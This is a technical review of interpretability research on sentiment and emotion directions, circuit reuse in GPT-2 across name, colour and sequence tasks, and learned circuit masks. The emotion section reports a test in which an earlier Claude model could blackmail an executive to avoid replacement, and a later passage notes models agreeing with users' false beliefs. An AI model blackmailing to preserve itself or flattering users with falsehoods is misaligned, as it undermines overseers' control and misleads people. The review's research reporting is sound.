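A direction that DAS learned from a few dozen adjectives in one template can reverse about half of the model's judgements on real phrases. The other directions point roughly the same way in the first layer but have less than a third of its effect on the treebank. The best patching results came from middle layers, where the directions may differ more. DAS may also have found the part of the signal that the model uses, because it is trained to change the model's output.

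DAS can overfit its training prompts or push activations into states the model never reaches by itself. Its success on treebank phrases, which were not in its training data, makes overfitting a less likely explanation. The share of reversed treebank phrases fell to 49.0% when DAS patched two dimensions instead of one, and to 39.4% when it patched three. The extra dimensions probably fitted peculiarities of the toy reviews.

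The published version adds a test on 2,000 full-length IMDB reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. Ablating the direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 57% (guessing would give 50%).

### The nine-head circuit

A direction shows where a model keeps information, but not which components write or read it. To find these components in GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to trace the answer back to the toy review.

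With a threshold of 5% damage to the logit difference, the search found four attention heads that directly affect the answer: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4. (The number before the point is the layer, counted from zero, and the number after it is the head.) Some heads at the last word, "is", look back at the adjective and the verb and copy their sentiment. But head 8.5 attended mostly to the second "movie", and head 9.2 attended to it too, even though that word is the same in every prompt and doesn't itself indicate whether the film was good.

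The outputs of two earlier heads, 7.1 and 7.5, reach 8.5 and 9.2. These two heads attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and the verb, and add this information to the residual stream at "movie". Patching their outputs along the routes through 8.5 and 9.2 changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%. Their outputs at other positions did not have this effect. A lower threshold for including heads added three more with similar roles, for a total of nine.

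| Role | Heads | Read from | Write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary writers | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | adjective and verb | second "movie" |
| Summary readers | 8.5, 9.10 | second "movie" | final "is" |
| Mixed reader | 9.2 | adjective and second "movie" | final "is" |
| Direct readers | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | adjective and verb | final "is" |

The model therefore finds the emotionally charged words, stores a summary of them at a later word, and uses both the summary and the original words when it answers.

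The researchers measured how much of this depends on the sentiment direction by patching the whole circuit at the adjective and the verb with activations from a review with the opposite sentiment. Patching along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3% of the answers and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%, compared with 97% and 75% when they patched along all directions.

The gap between 58.3% and 97% understates the direction's importance. A 75% drop in the logit difference can reverse nearly every answer only if 100% means a complete reversal, which is how the paper defines the scale in its other patching experiments. On that scale the answer changes at around 50%, so an average drop of 54.8% is only just past that point, and many prompts fall short of it. Measured by the logit difference, the single direction accounts for 54.8 ÷ 75 = 73% of the circuit's effect. The remaining quarter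 or so comes from other directions, which may carry more specific information about the words.

The rest of the model kept running during the patch, so the result shows how much the circuit can change the answer, but not whether the nine heads could produce it alone. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test checked whether their 26 heads could perform their task without the rest of the model. The search for the nine heads also concentrated on attention heads, but the negation examples below suggest that MLP blocks contribute too.

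### Summaries at commas and full stops

A second task depends more on the summaries. Tigges and colleagues wrote short stories in which, for example, Carl hates parties and avoids them while Jack loves parties and joins them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "Jack feels very". The model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous", which requires it to track each man's feelings separately. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this.

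At the final word, the most important heads attend to the repeated "Jack" and to "feels". The heads that supply information to these two words attend mostly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". So the model stores Jack's attitude at the comma, moves it to his name near the end, and reads it from there. Three heads (12.2, 14.4 and 20.10) collect information from the comma when they operate at the name, and read from the name when they operate at the last word. Unlike an ordinary function, which does the same job wherever a program calls it, these heads do different jobs at different positions in the text.

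The researchers compared the stored copy with the original words by patching value vectors, the content that heads pick up from each position. They froze the attention patterns so that attention could not shift to other positions. Patching the phrases before the commas, while the punctuation kept its original values, changed the logit difference by −38%. Patching only the commas and full stops changed it by −37%, and patching everything changed it by −75%, the sum of the two.

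The 2023 paper describes the second patch as covering the commas alone, and the published version says that it covers the full stops as well. The numbers are the same. The published version also repeats the experiment in six other models, which are less tidy:

| Model | Phrases only | Punctuation only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | −38% | −37% | −75% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −46% | −68% | −152% |
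| Mistral-7B | −16% | −100% | −155% |
| Gemma-2B | −68% | −42% | −152% |
| Gemma-7B | −42% | −52% | −120% |
| Qwen-1.8B | −71% | −72% | −181% |
| Qwen-7B | −32% | −36% | −145% |

Punctuation matters in all seven models, but the even split in Pythia-2.8B is not typical. In Mistral-7B, punctuation matters six times as much as the phrases. In Qwen-7B, the separate effects of punctuation and phrases add up to less than half of their joint effect. Either copy of the sentiment information may be enough to keep Qwen-7B's answer mostly intact, much as backup heads preserve performance on the Mary-and-John task after ablation.

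Punctuation also matters more, relative to the phrases before it, when more text follows. In another version of the stories, each preference ends in a full stop, and the researchers inserted irrelevant details after it, such as the colour of the person's hat. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio was 0.29 with nothing inserted, 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22, where patching the full stops had the larger effect. The starting ratio is well below the near-equality in the first experiment, which patched commas too. The researchers suggest that summaries may matter even more in long documents, but they are extrapolating from a single template and at most 22 inserted tokens, which is about one sentence.

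The same storage occurs in sentences that people wrote. Tigges and colleagues selected treebank sentences with at least one comma that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. Ablating the DAS direction at every token and in every layer lowered it to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model had 50 points of accuracy to lose, and the loss was

(100 − 62) ÷ (100 − 50) = 38 ÷ 50 = 76%

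of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions cost less than one point. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. This is a loss of 18 points, or 36% of the above-chance part, and 18 ÷ 38 = 47% of the loss from ablating the direction everywhere. The 2023 abstract reports the 76% and 36%, and the published one reports the raw accuracies, but the measurements did not change.

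The "nearly half" figure depends on the metric, however. Ablating the direction everywhere reduced the logit difference by 71%, while ablating it only at commas reduced it by 18%, about a quarter as much. Accuracy can exaggerate the importance of commas if many sentences are close to the boundary, where a small change is enough to flip the answer. By either measure, almost all of the commas' contribution is sentiment. Replacing the whole residual stream at each comma with the average for commas lowered accuracy by 19 points, one more than removing the single direction there.

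These experiments show that a model uses one variable in several tasks, including toy reviews, treebank sentences, IMDB reviews and mood stories, but not that it uses one circuit for all of them. The nine heads are in GPT-2 small and the comma-reading heads are in Pythia-2.8B, so the two circuits cannot share components. Within Pythia-2.8B, the heads that respond to patched phrases only partly overlap with those that respond to patched commas, which suggests that the model uses partly different components even to read the same variable from two places.

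### Negation, sarcasm and other context

In the toy reviews, a positive word always means a positive review. In ordinary language, negation can reverse a word's sentiment, so "You never fail" is praise even though "fail" is a negative word. A separate sentiment module would have to handle negation itself or take the result from another part of the model.

Tigges and colleagues tested 27 short negated phrases in GPT-2 small. They measured the value along the sentiment direction at the negated word, such as "fail", after the first and tenth layers. The sign changed between these layers in 78% of the phrases when they found the direction with PCA, 89% with mean difference, 96% with k-means and DAS, and 100% with logistic regression. The model therefore updates the sentiment at the negated word itself.

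They also examined neurons that write along the direction. One in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". One of its inputs is a head in layer 1 that attends from "hesitate" to the preceding word when that word is "not" but doesn't when it is "always". A neuron in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions like "didn't", and another in layer 6 responds to "but" after "not bad". These neurons look more like special cases than a single routine for negation. The researchers call the examples anecdotal, and so few neurons cannot rule out a general routine elsewhere.

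Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, compared all twelve layers of the same model. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differed in an emotionally charged word and patched activations at that word. Layers 0 to 3 had the largest effects. Another experiment used 8,000 pairs that covered negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and film genre, among other things. ("Haunting" is praise for a horror film but not for a romantic comedy.) Simple negation and sarcasm had their largest effects in layer 11, the last one. Because layers 9 to 11 contributed most to nearly every kind of context, Hatua concluded that GPT-2 uses one "non-modular" mechanism for all of them. Double negation and genre did not fit this pattern, since their effects peaked in layers 1 and 2 respectively.

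There are reasons to doubt this conclusion. Hatua measured each patch with a classifier that reads the model's final layer. A change in layer 11 reaches that classifier directly, while a change in layer 4 must first pass through seven more layers, which can weaken it. Late layers may therefore score highly regardless of where the model works out the negation. The second experiment also included pairs that only swap a positive word for a negative one, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", and these peaked in layer 11 too. Similar swaps had peaked in layer 0 in the first experiment, so the peak must have moved for reasons unrelated to context.

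Another problem is that one of the sarcasm pairs changes "amazing weather" to "decent weather" after a sarcastic "Perfect". The change weakens the praise, but both sentences are still sarcastic, so comparing them cannot isolate how the model recognises sarcasm.

The counts also conflict. The paper describes 14 kinds of context but reports results for 15. It reports that seven peaked in layers 0 to 2, but also that layers 9, 10 and 11 were the three most important for 13 of them. The peak layer is always among the top three, so both statements can be true only if they rely on different measures.

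Even if the layers are correctly identified, this does not show that the processing is non-modular in the sense used here. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, so negation and sarcasm could rely on the same layer without sharing any heads or neurons. Shared components would be evidence of reuse, which is part of what makes a circuit a subroutine.

Two studies from 2026 place negation in the middle of the network instead, although neither tests sentiment. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and focused on statements about abilities. They patched attention outputs at the last token before the predicted word. A few heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 small had the largest effects, especially 5.11 and 4.4, while ablating random heads made little difference.

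The paper's score is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative text minus its log-probability after the negated text. The paper counts a negative score as a success, meaning the word is more likely after the negation. This looks backwards, because "Paris is not the capital of" should make "France" less likely, and the rule counts that as a failure. The finding about layers is less affected, because a head matters to it if it moves the score in either direction. But the claim that ablating these heads makes the model worse at handling negation depends on the rule. The effect also reversed on xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, where ablating eight heads lowered the average score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755.

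*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer over the wrong one on only 50.5% of the negated prompts. But adding "not" shifted the logits towards the right answer 97.4% of the time, so the model was reacting to the negation and something was overriding it.

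The researchers disabled attention heads by letting them attend only to the first token and the current one, so they could not fetch information from the rest of the text. Disabling all attention from a well-chosen later layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy to 67.8%. The late heads had been promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian". Disabling attention around layer 14 made the model worse at negation.

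Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the middle layers suppress everything related to the negated concept or build a new representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" becomes something close to "solid". They looked at which words the attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 promoted or suppressed, and used another language model to judge whether those words were relevant. More than 80% of the examples showed signs of a constructed representation and more than 30% showed signs of suppression, with both most common at layer 14. Layer 14 of Llama's 32 layers is at a similar relative depth to layers 4 to 6 of the 12 in GPT-2 small.

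| Study | Model | Sentences | Measure | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | GPT-2 small | short phrases such as "never fail" | sentiment value at the negated word | sign changes within the first several layers |
| Hatua | GPT-2 small | opinions with negation or sarcasm | classifier on the final layer | layer 11 of 0–11 |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 small | statements about abilities | probability of a target word | layers 4–6 of 0–11 |
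| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | questions about categories | logits of two answers | around layer 14 of 32 |

Much of the disagreement may come from measuring different stages of one process. Information about "not" has to reach the negated word before the model can combine the two, and in Llama a simple classifier could detect it there by layer 4. The combined meaning then has to reach the end of the sentence. A study that measures at the negated word will locate negation in early layers, one that intervenes at the last token will locate it in middle layers, and one that reads the final layer will tend to locate it in late layers.

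The tasks differ as well. "Not good" suggests "bad", whereas an animal that is not an amphibian could be many things. Factual prompts also activate strong associations, like the one between Paris and France, that compete with the negation. None of the four studies tests whether a model uses the same heads for "not good" and "not an amphibian". Researchers would have to run both kinds of sentence through one model, patch the same positions and score the model's own answers. Negation is a plausible candidate for a shared subroutine, but there is little evidence so far that models use it for sentiment.

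### Emotion in larger models

Work on larger models has moved from a single positive–negative scale to particular emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the residual stream over those stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. This is close to the mean-difference method. They also removed directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

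The main axis of variation among the resulting 171 vectors runs from negative to positive emotions. It accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The next axis accounts for 15% and roughly separates calm emotions from intense ones. So the sentiment direction in small models has a counterpart in a much larger model, where it is one of several dimensions. Tigges and colleagues had suspected that their direction might split into more specific ones. The researchers at Anthropic do not find the structure surprising, because the emotion words alone might produce something similar.

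Sonnet 4.5 also handles negation in much the same way. At the emotion word, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produce similar values in early layers, but by late layers the value for the negated version drops almost to zero. The colon that marks the start of the model's turn parallels the commas that hold summaries. Emotion values at this colon had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply that followed, against 0.59 for the punctuation at the end of the user's message. This comparison used only eight prompts. Unlike Tigges and colleagues, who patched the commas, Sofroniew and colleagues did not patch the colon to see whether the reply would change.

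In the clearest new evidence of reuse, the model seems to apply one general scheme for representing speakers' emotions, whoever is talking. It represents the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other speaker's along a second set, nearly at right angles to the first. The vectors for the user's emotion during the user's turn closely match those for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn, and conversations between two invented people give nearly the same result.

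The claim that these vectors affect only the tone of the model's writing is harder to defend. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its preference for that activity by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. In a test where an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. Changing one of these vectors to adjust the model's tone might therefore also change its decisions.

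The Anthropic study finds vectors but does not identify the components that write and read them. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) looks for such components by zeroing one attention head at a time and measuring how far the residual stream moves along an emotion's direction. The measurement comes right after the attention step in the same layer, so it captures what a head writes but not whether later layers use it. To test this, the paper also ablates and strengthens the selected heads.

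*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces heads at two depths in a model that takes both images and text. Heads that contribute by layer 19 tend to serve one group of emotions each, while later heads serve all of them. Earlier neurons respond to causes of an emotion, such as killing, and later neurons respond to the emotion itself, such as anger. If language-only models have the same arrangement, the last stage of the emotion circuit would most resemble a subroutine, because different emotions share the heads that express them.

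## One circuit for two tasks in GPT-2: naming a person and naming a colour

The Mary-and-John circuit is a good place to look for reuse because researchers know what most of its heads do. If GPT-2 uses the same heads in the same way on a task that doesn't involve people's names, part of the circuit may be a subroutine.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. A reader could complete the sentence by listing the names, crossing out any repeated name and choosing the one left. Wang and colleagues concluded that a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small follows roughly this procedure, and they sorted the heads into seven classes.

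| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | record that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | copy information about "John" to the next word |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | record the repetition by another route |
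| Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | the names | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

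On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vectors for various names and passed each one through each head's output matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name. Over 95% of the time, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

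The inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, its position in the sentence, or both. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, where the names had traded places or random names had replaced them. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position information is right and −1 if it is reversed. The value of t is 1 if the information about the name is right, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it is reversed. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), so the model prefers "John". Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. A signal to avoid a certain position could work just as well for words that aren't names.

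The table covers only attention heads. The MLP blocks kept running in all of these experiments, and the model cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer.

### Induction heads and backup heads

Induction heads are not specific to this task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them as completing repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

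This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head first copies information about "cat" into the residual stream at "sat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head uses this information to attend to "sat" and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running the model on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that came next the first time and raise that token's logit. Because the sequence is random, familiar phrases cannot explain this behaviour.

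In the Mary-and-John sentence, an induction head at the second "John" attends to "went", as expected. Predicting "went" there would be useless, but the inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to its first occurrence. GPT-2 is therefore using a general mechanism for an unusual purpose. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is encoded.

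Four of the eight backup heads already behave like weak name movers in the intact model. The other four vary more. For example, two attend equally to both names and copy both.

When the name movers are knocked out, the negative name movers account for some of the compensation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it mainly lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers are about to repeat from the context. This account explains 76.9% of the head's effect. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before the negative heads run, so they have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the negative heads. This part is a side effect of copy suppression and does not require a spare copy of the name movers.

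Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout causes the redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, since *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also finds compensation in ordinary text, especially for heads in later layers, but it rarely makes up for the loss exactly.

### When both names are repeated

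The three-step procedure should go wrong when both names occur twice, because crossing out repeated names leaves none. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

The procedure does not explain why the model was still usually right. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared the full model with the isolated 26-head circuit on such sentences.

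| Sentence | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The isolated circuit does better than the full model because researchers isolate it by ablating everything else, which cuts every route into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit can therefore detect only John's repetition, so it always suppresses "John". In the full model, inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between "John" and the repeated "Mary".

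Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for these sentences and found two. Both contained all the original heads, and they shared 92% and 85% of their edges with the original circuit. The three-step procedure is therefore an incomplete description of what the heads do, because they are useful more widely than it would predict.

### A question about colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the model also uses the circuit for a task with different grammar and subject matter. In their Colored Objects task, the prompt begins with a worked example consisting of a list of three coloured objects on a table, a question about the colour of one, and the answer. A second list follows, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. The prompt ends with "What color is the pencil?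 A:", and the model should continue with "Blue".

GPT-2 small does the colour task badly, so the researchers used the larger GPT-2 Medium. They first repeated the Mary-and-John analysis on it and found the same classes of heads. In GPT-2 Medium, though, the negative mover, head 19.1, helps the model by attending to the second "John" and lowering the logit of "John", whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer.

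For the question about the pencil, path patching revealed these steps:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads such as 6.4 and 9.3 attend to the first "pencil" or the word after it.
2. At the final colon, heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 attend to "pencil" and "color" in the question. Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherers, because they bring information about the question to the position where the model answers.
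3. Mover heads attend from the colon to the three colours and copy the one they attend to most. The two most important, 15.14 and 16.15, are also important movers in the name task.

In the colour task, content gathering replaces the name task's suppression step. The repeated word now identifies the object whose colour the model must name, rather than a word to avoid. To test this step, the researchers prevented the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the accuracy of picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy essentially unchanged, at 49.9%.

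The two circuits overlap heavily. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, which gave 32 different heads across both tasks. Of these, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. The other seven were the three inhibition heads and the negative mover from the name task, and three content gatherers from the colour task. The percentage depends on the 2% threshold, which they chose as the smallest that included the heads they had identified for both tasks. Still, the name and colour circuits each overlapped far less with circuits for comparing years and recalling capital cities, at 17% to 25%.

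### Activating the missing step

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the second list, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Inhibition heads could have helped by steering the movers away from the two wrong colours. They were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example. Replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover directed most of its attention to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is doing nothing.

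Merullo and colleagues therefore made these four heads behave as they do in the name task. At the final colon, they forced heads 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 and 19.1 to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They changed no weights and let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover (19.1) | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
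| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention corrected most of the errors without causing new ones. It is useful as a test of how the heads are connected, but not as a practical repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong before they could direct the heads to them.

The negative mover's contribution is weak evidence about those connections. It lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers should help on almost any task. The inhibition heads are more informative because in the name task they work mainly by changing where the movers attend. If the same connection exists in the colour task, the movers should attend less to the wrong colours.

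Even on the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The mover heads' direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Head 12.3 also lowers the logits of the colours directly, but not by enough to explain the improvement in accuracy.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, since heads shared by several tasks often produce distinct outputs for each one (*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, 2026). Merullo and colleagues took a causal relationship from the name task and correctly predicted its effect in the colour task. The prediction could easily have failed, for example if the movers had responded to inhibition only when choosing between names.

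The content-gathering test lacks one control, because its random heads do not show what would happen if four arbitrary heads attended to the wrong colours. A follow-up paper, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), partly fills this gap for GPT-2 small. The researchers replaced the output of inhibition head 8.10 with a vector pointing along a single direction taken from the head's weights. Scaling the vector one way shifted a name mover's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way shifted attention away from the second. Random heads did not have this effect. The result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the inhibition signal is mostly about position.

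The follow-up added a third task, in which the prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and requires the model to name the missing one. Setting the inhibition signal according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, the same intervention gave about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The signal became less precise as the list grew, and at around nine or ten objects the regions that represented different positions began to break up, so the subroutine, if it is one, can handle only a short list.

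GPT-2 Medium doesn't use its inhibition heads properly on the colour task by itself, and Merullo and colleagues suspect that this is because the information arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not have identified which object the question is about by the time inhibition has to begin. This is the problem of fixed layer order described in the comparison with software.

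### Continuing a sequence

The name and colour tasks share a way of choosing among words already in the prompt. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies tasks where the answer is a word not in the prompt. GPT-2 small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months, embedded in short sentences about, for instance, people's birthdays. The numbers went only from 1 to 12, to match the months.

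The circuits for all three tasks contained heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. Removing any one of these heads from a circuit lowered that circuit's score by 28% to 73%. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals out of order, it attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral. Head 7.11 carries the information to the end of the prompt, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member.

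The MLP block in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next member of a sequence. Lan and colleagues decoded the residual stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. The top prediction changed from the latest member before this block to the next member after it in 91% of prompts with number words, 97% with months and over 99% with numerals.

They also ran each task with only one circuit left intact. The scores are percentages of the full model's logit difference.

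| Circuit left intact | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Mary-and-John | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The Mary-and-John circuit is useless for continuing sequences, so the high scores elsewhere aren't just due to heads that any task would need. But the sharing is uneven. The number-words circuit contains almost all of the numerals circuit, which handles months very well, but the months circuit handles numerals poorly.

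Even a shared head may not do quite the same job in each circuit. Given a numeral, head 9.1 promotes the next number 87% of the time. Given "February", it does not promote "March" but sometimes promotes "third". Removing the head still lowers the score of the circuit for months by 43%, but other components must produce the name of the month.

Lan and colleagues found similar heads in the larger Llama-2-7B, including head 5.25, which detects sequences, and head 20.17, which promotes the next member. Removing a sequence circuit's 80 to 90 heads ruined 92% to 100% of the model's correct answers to two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing random sets of 100 heads ruined 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. This suggests arithmetic depends on some of the same heads, but the test prompts all involved numbers, dates or sequences, so the model might have lost unrelated abilities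 too.

### What the GPT-2 results leave open

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they knew it from earlier work and had noticed that it seemed to need the same strategy as the name task. Their result shows that GPT-2 Medium can reuse part of a circuit, but not how often it does.

The experiments also do not show that the shared heads can be altered safely. Merullo and colleagues changed attention only while the model was answering questions about colours, and did not check how a permanent change would affect its processing of other text. In *Talking Heads*, they found that the inhibition heads are also active in ordinary lists and wherever the model should avoid repeating a word, so altering them could affect far more than two tasks.

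In larger models, the two tasks may use the same functions without using the same heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task and found that the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the important heads in GPT-2 XL were still movers, so the model may contain several copies of the same operation and rely mainly on different copies for different tasks. Repairing the copy used for names might therefore leave the one used for colours unchanged.

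The circuit's layout can also differ between model families. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads on the name task in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Removing 80% of the logit difference required ablating two to five heads in Pythia but only one in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, a design in Qwen2.5 where several heads share keys and values, though the two families also differ in training. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in the first attention layer, and ablating that layer also destroyed factual recall. A component that early may prepare the text for nearly every task, so the result may show a general bottleneck rather than a compact circuit for choosing names.

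Much larger models show some evidence of shared heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares judging whether a statement is false with agreeing with a user's false belief. In twelve models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, a median of 67% of the most important heads were the same for both tasks. But when Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, agreement with false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads carry information relevant to both tasks, but they were necessary for only one. A third task, agreeing with opinions that have no right answer, used many of the same heads, but there they wrote along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors.

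*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes from the GPT-2 studies that circuits can be reused, but that researchers should not assume a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

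## Combining circuits for string editing

Merullo and colleagues found that the name and colour tasks share heads in GPT-2, but nobody could have predicted how much those tasks ought to share. Mondorf and colleagues instead used tasks with known relationships. They trained a transformer on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, found a circuit for each, and combined pairs of circuits to see what the merged circuits could do.

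### The ten operations

Six of the operations take a single string.

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings and either join them, in one order or the other, or delete one. Prompts can also nest operations. For example, the correct output for "echo reverse A B C" is C B A A.

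The model has about 58 million parameters, with six layers each in its encoder and decoder. The encoder processes the whole prompt, and the decoder generates the answer one symbol at a time, using cross-attention to get information from the encoder. After training on about 83,000 examples, many of them nested, the model's accuracy was 94% to 100% on single-string operations and 83% to 100% on the others.

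### Learning a mask

Mondorf and colleagues treat the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem. Their 15,360 nodes are the entries of the output of every attention and MLP block. They apply the mask using the formula given earlier, with each node's average over prompts for the task as the replacement value.

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, and a mask value that jumps between 0 and 1 does not. The researchers therefore give each node an adjustable number sᵢ and compute its mask value with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

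mᵢ = σ(β · sᵢ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β · sᵢ))

The factor β sets how steep the curve is, and it grows during training. When β is 1, a node with s = 0.05 has a mask value of 0.51 and a node with s = −0.05 has a mask value of 0.49, so both are about half on and the gradient can push either of them up or down. When β is 20, the values are 0.73 and 0.27. At 200, the usual final setting, they are within 0.0001 of 1 and 0, and rounding them changes almost nothing.

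The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts every sᵢ to minimise

cross-entropy(full model's output, masked model's output) + λ · Σᵢ mᵢ

The first term is smallest when the masked model gives the same probabilities as the full one, and the second penalises every node that stays on. This technique, called continuous sparsification, began as a way to prune weights, but Mondorf and colleagues apply it to activations.

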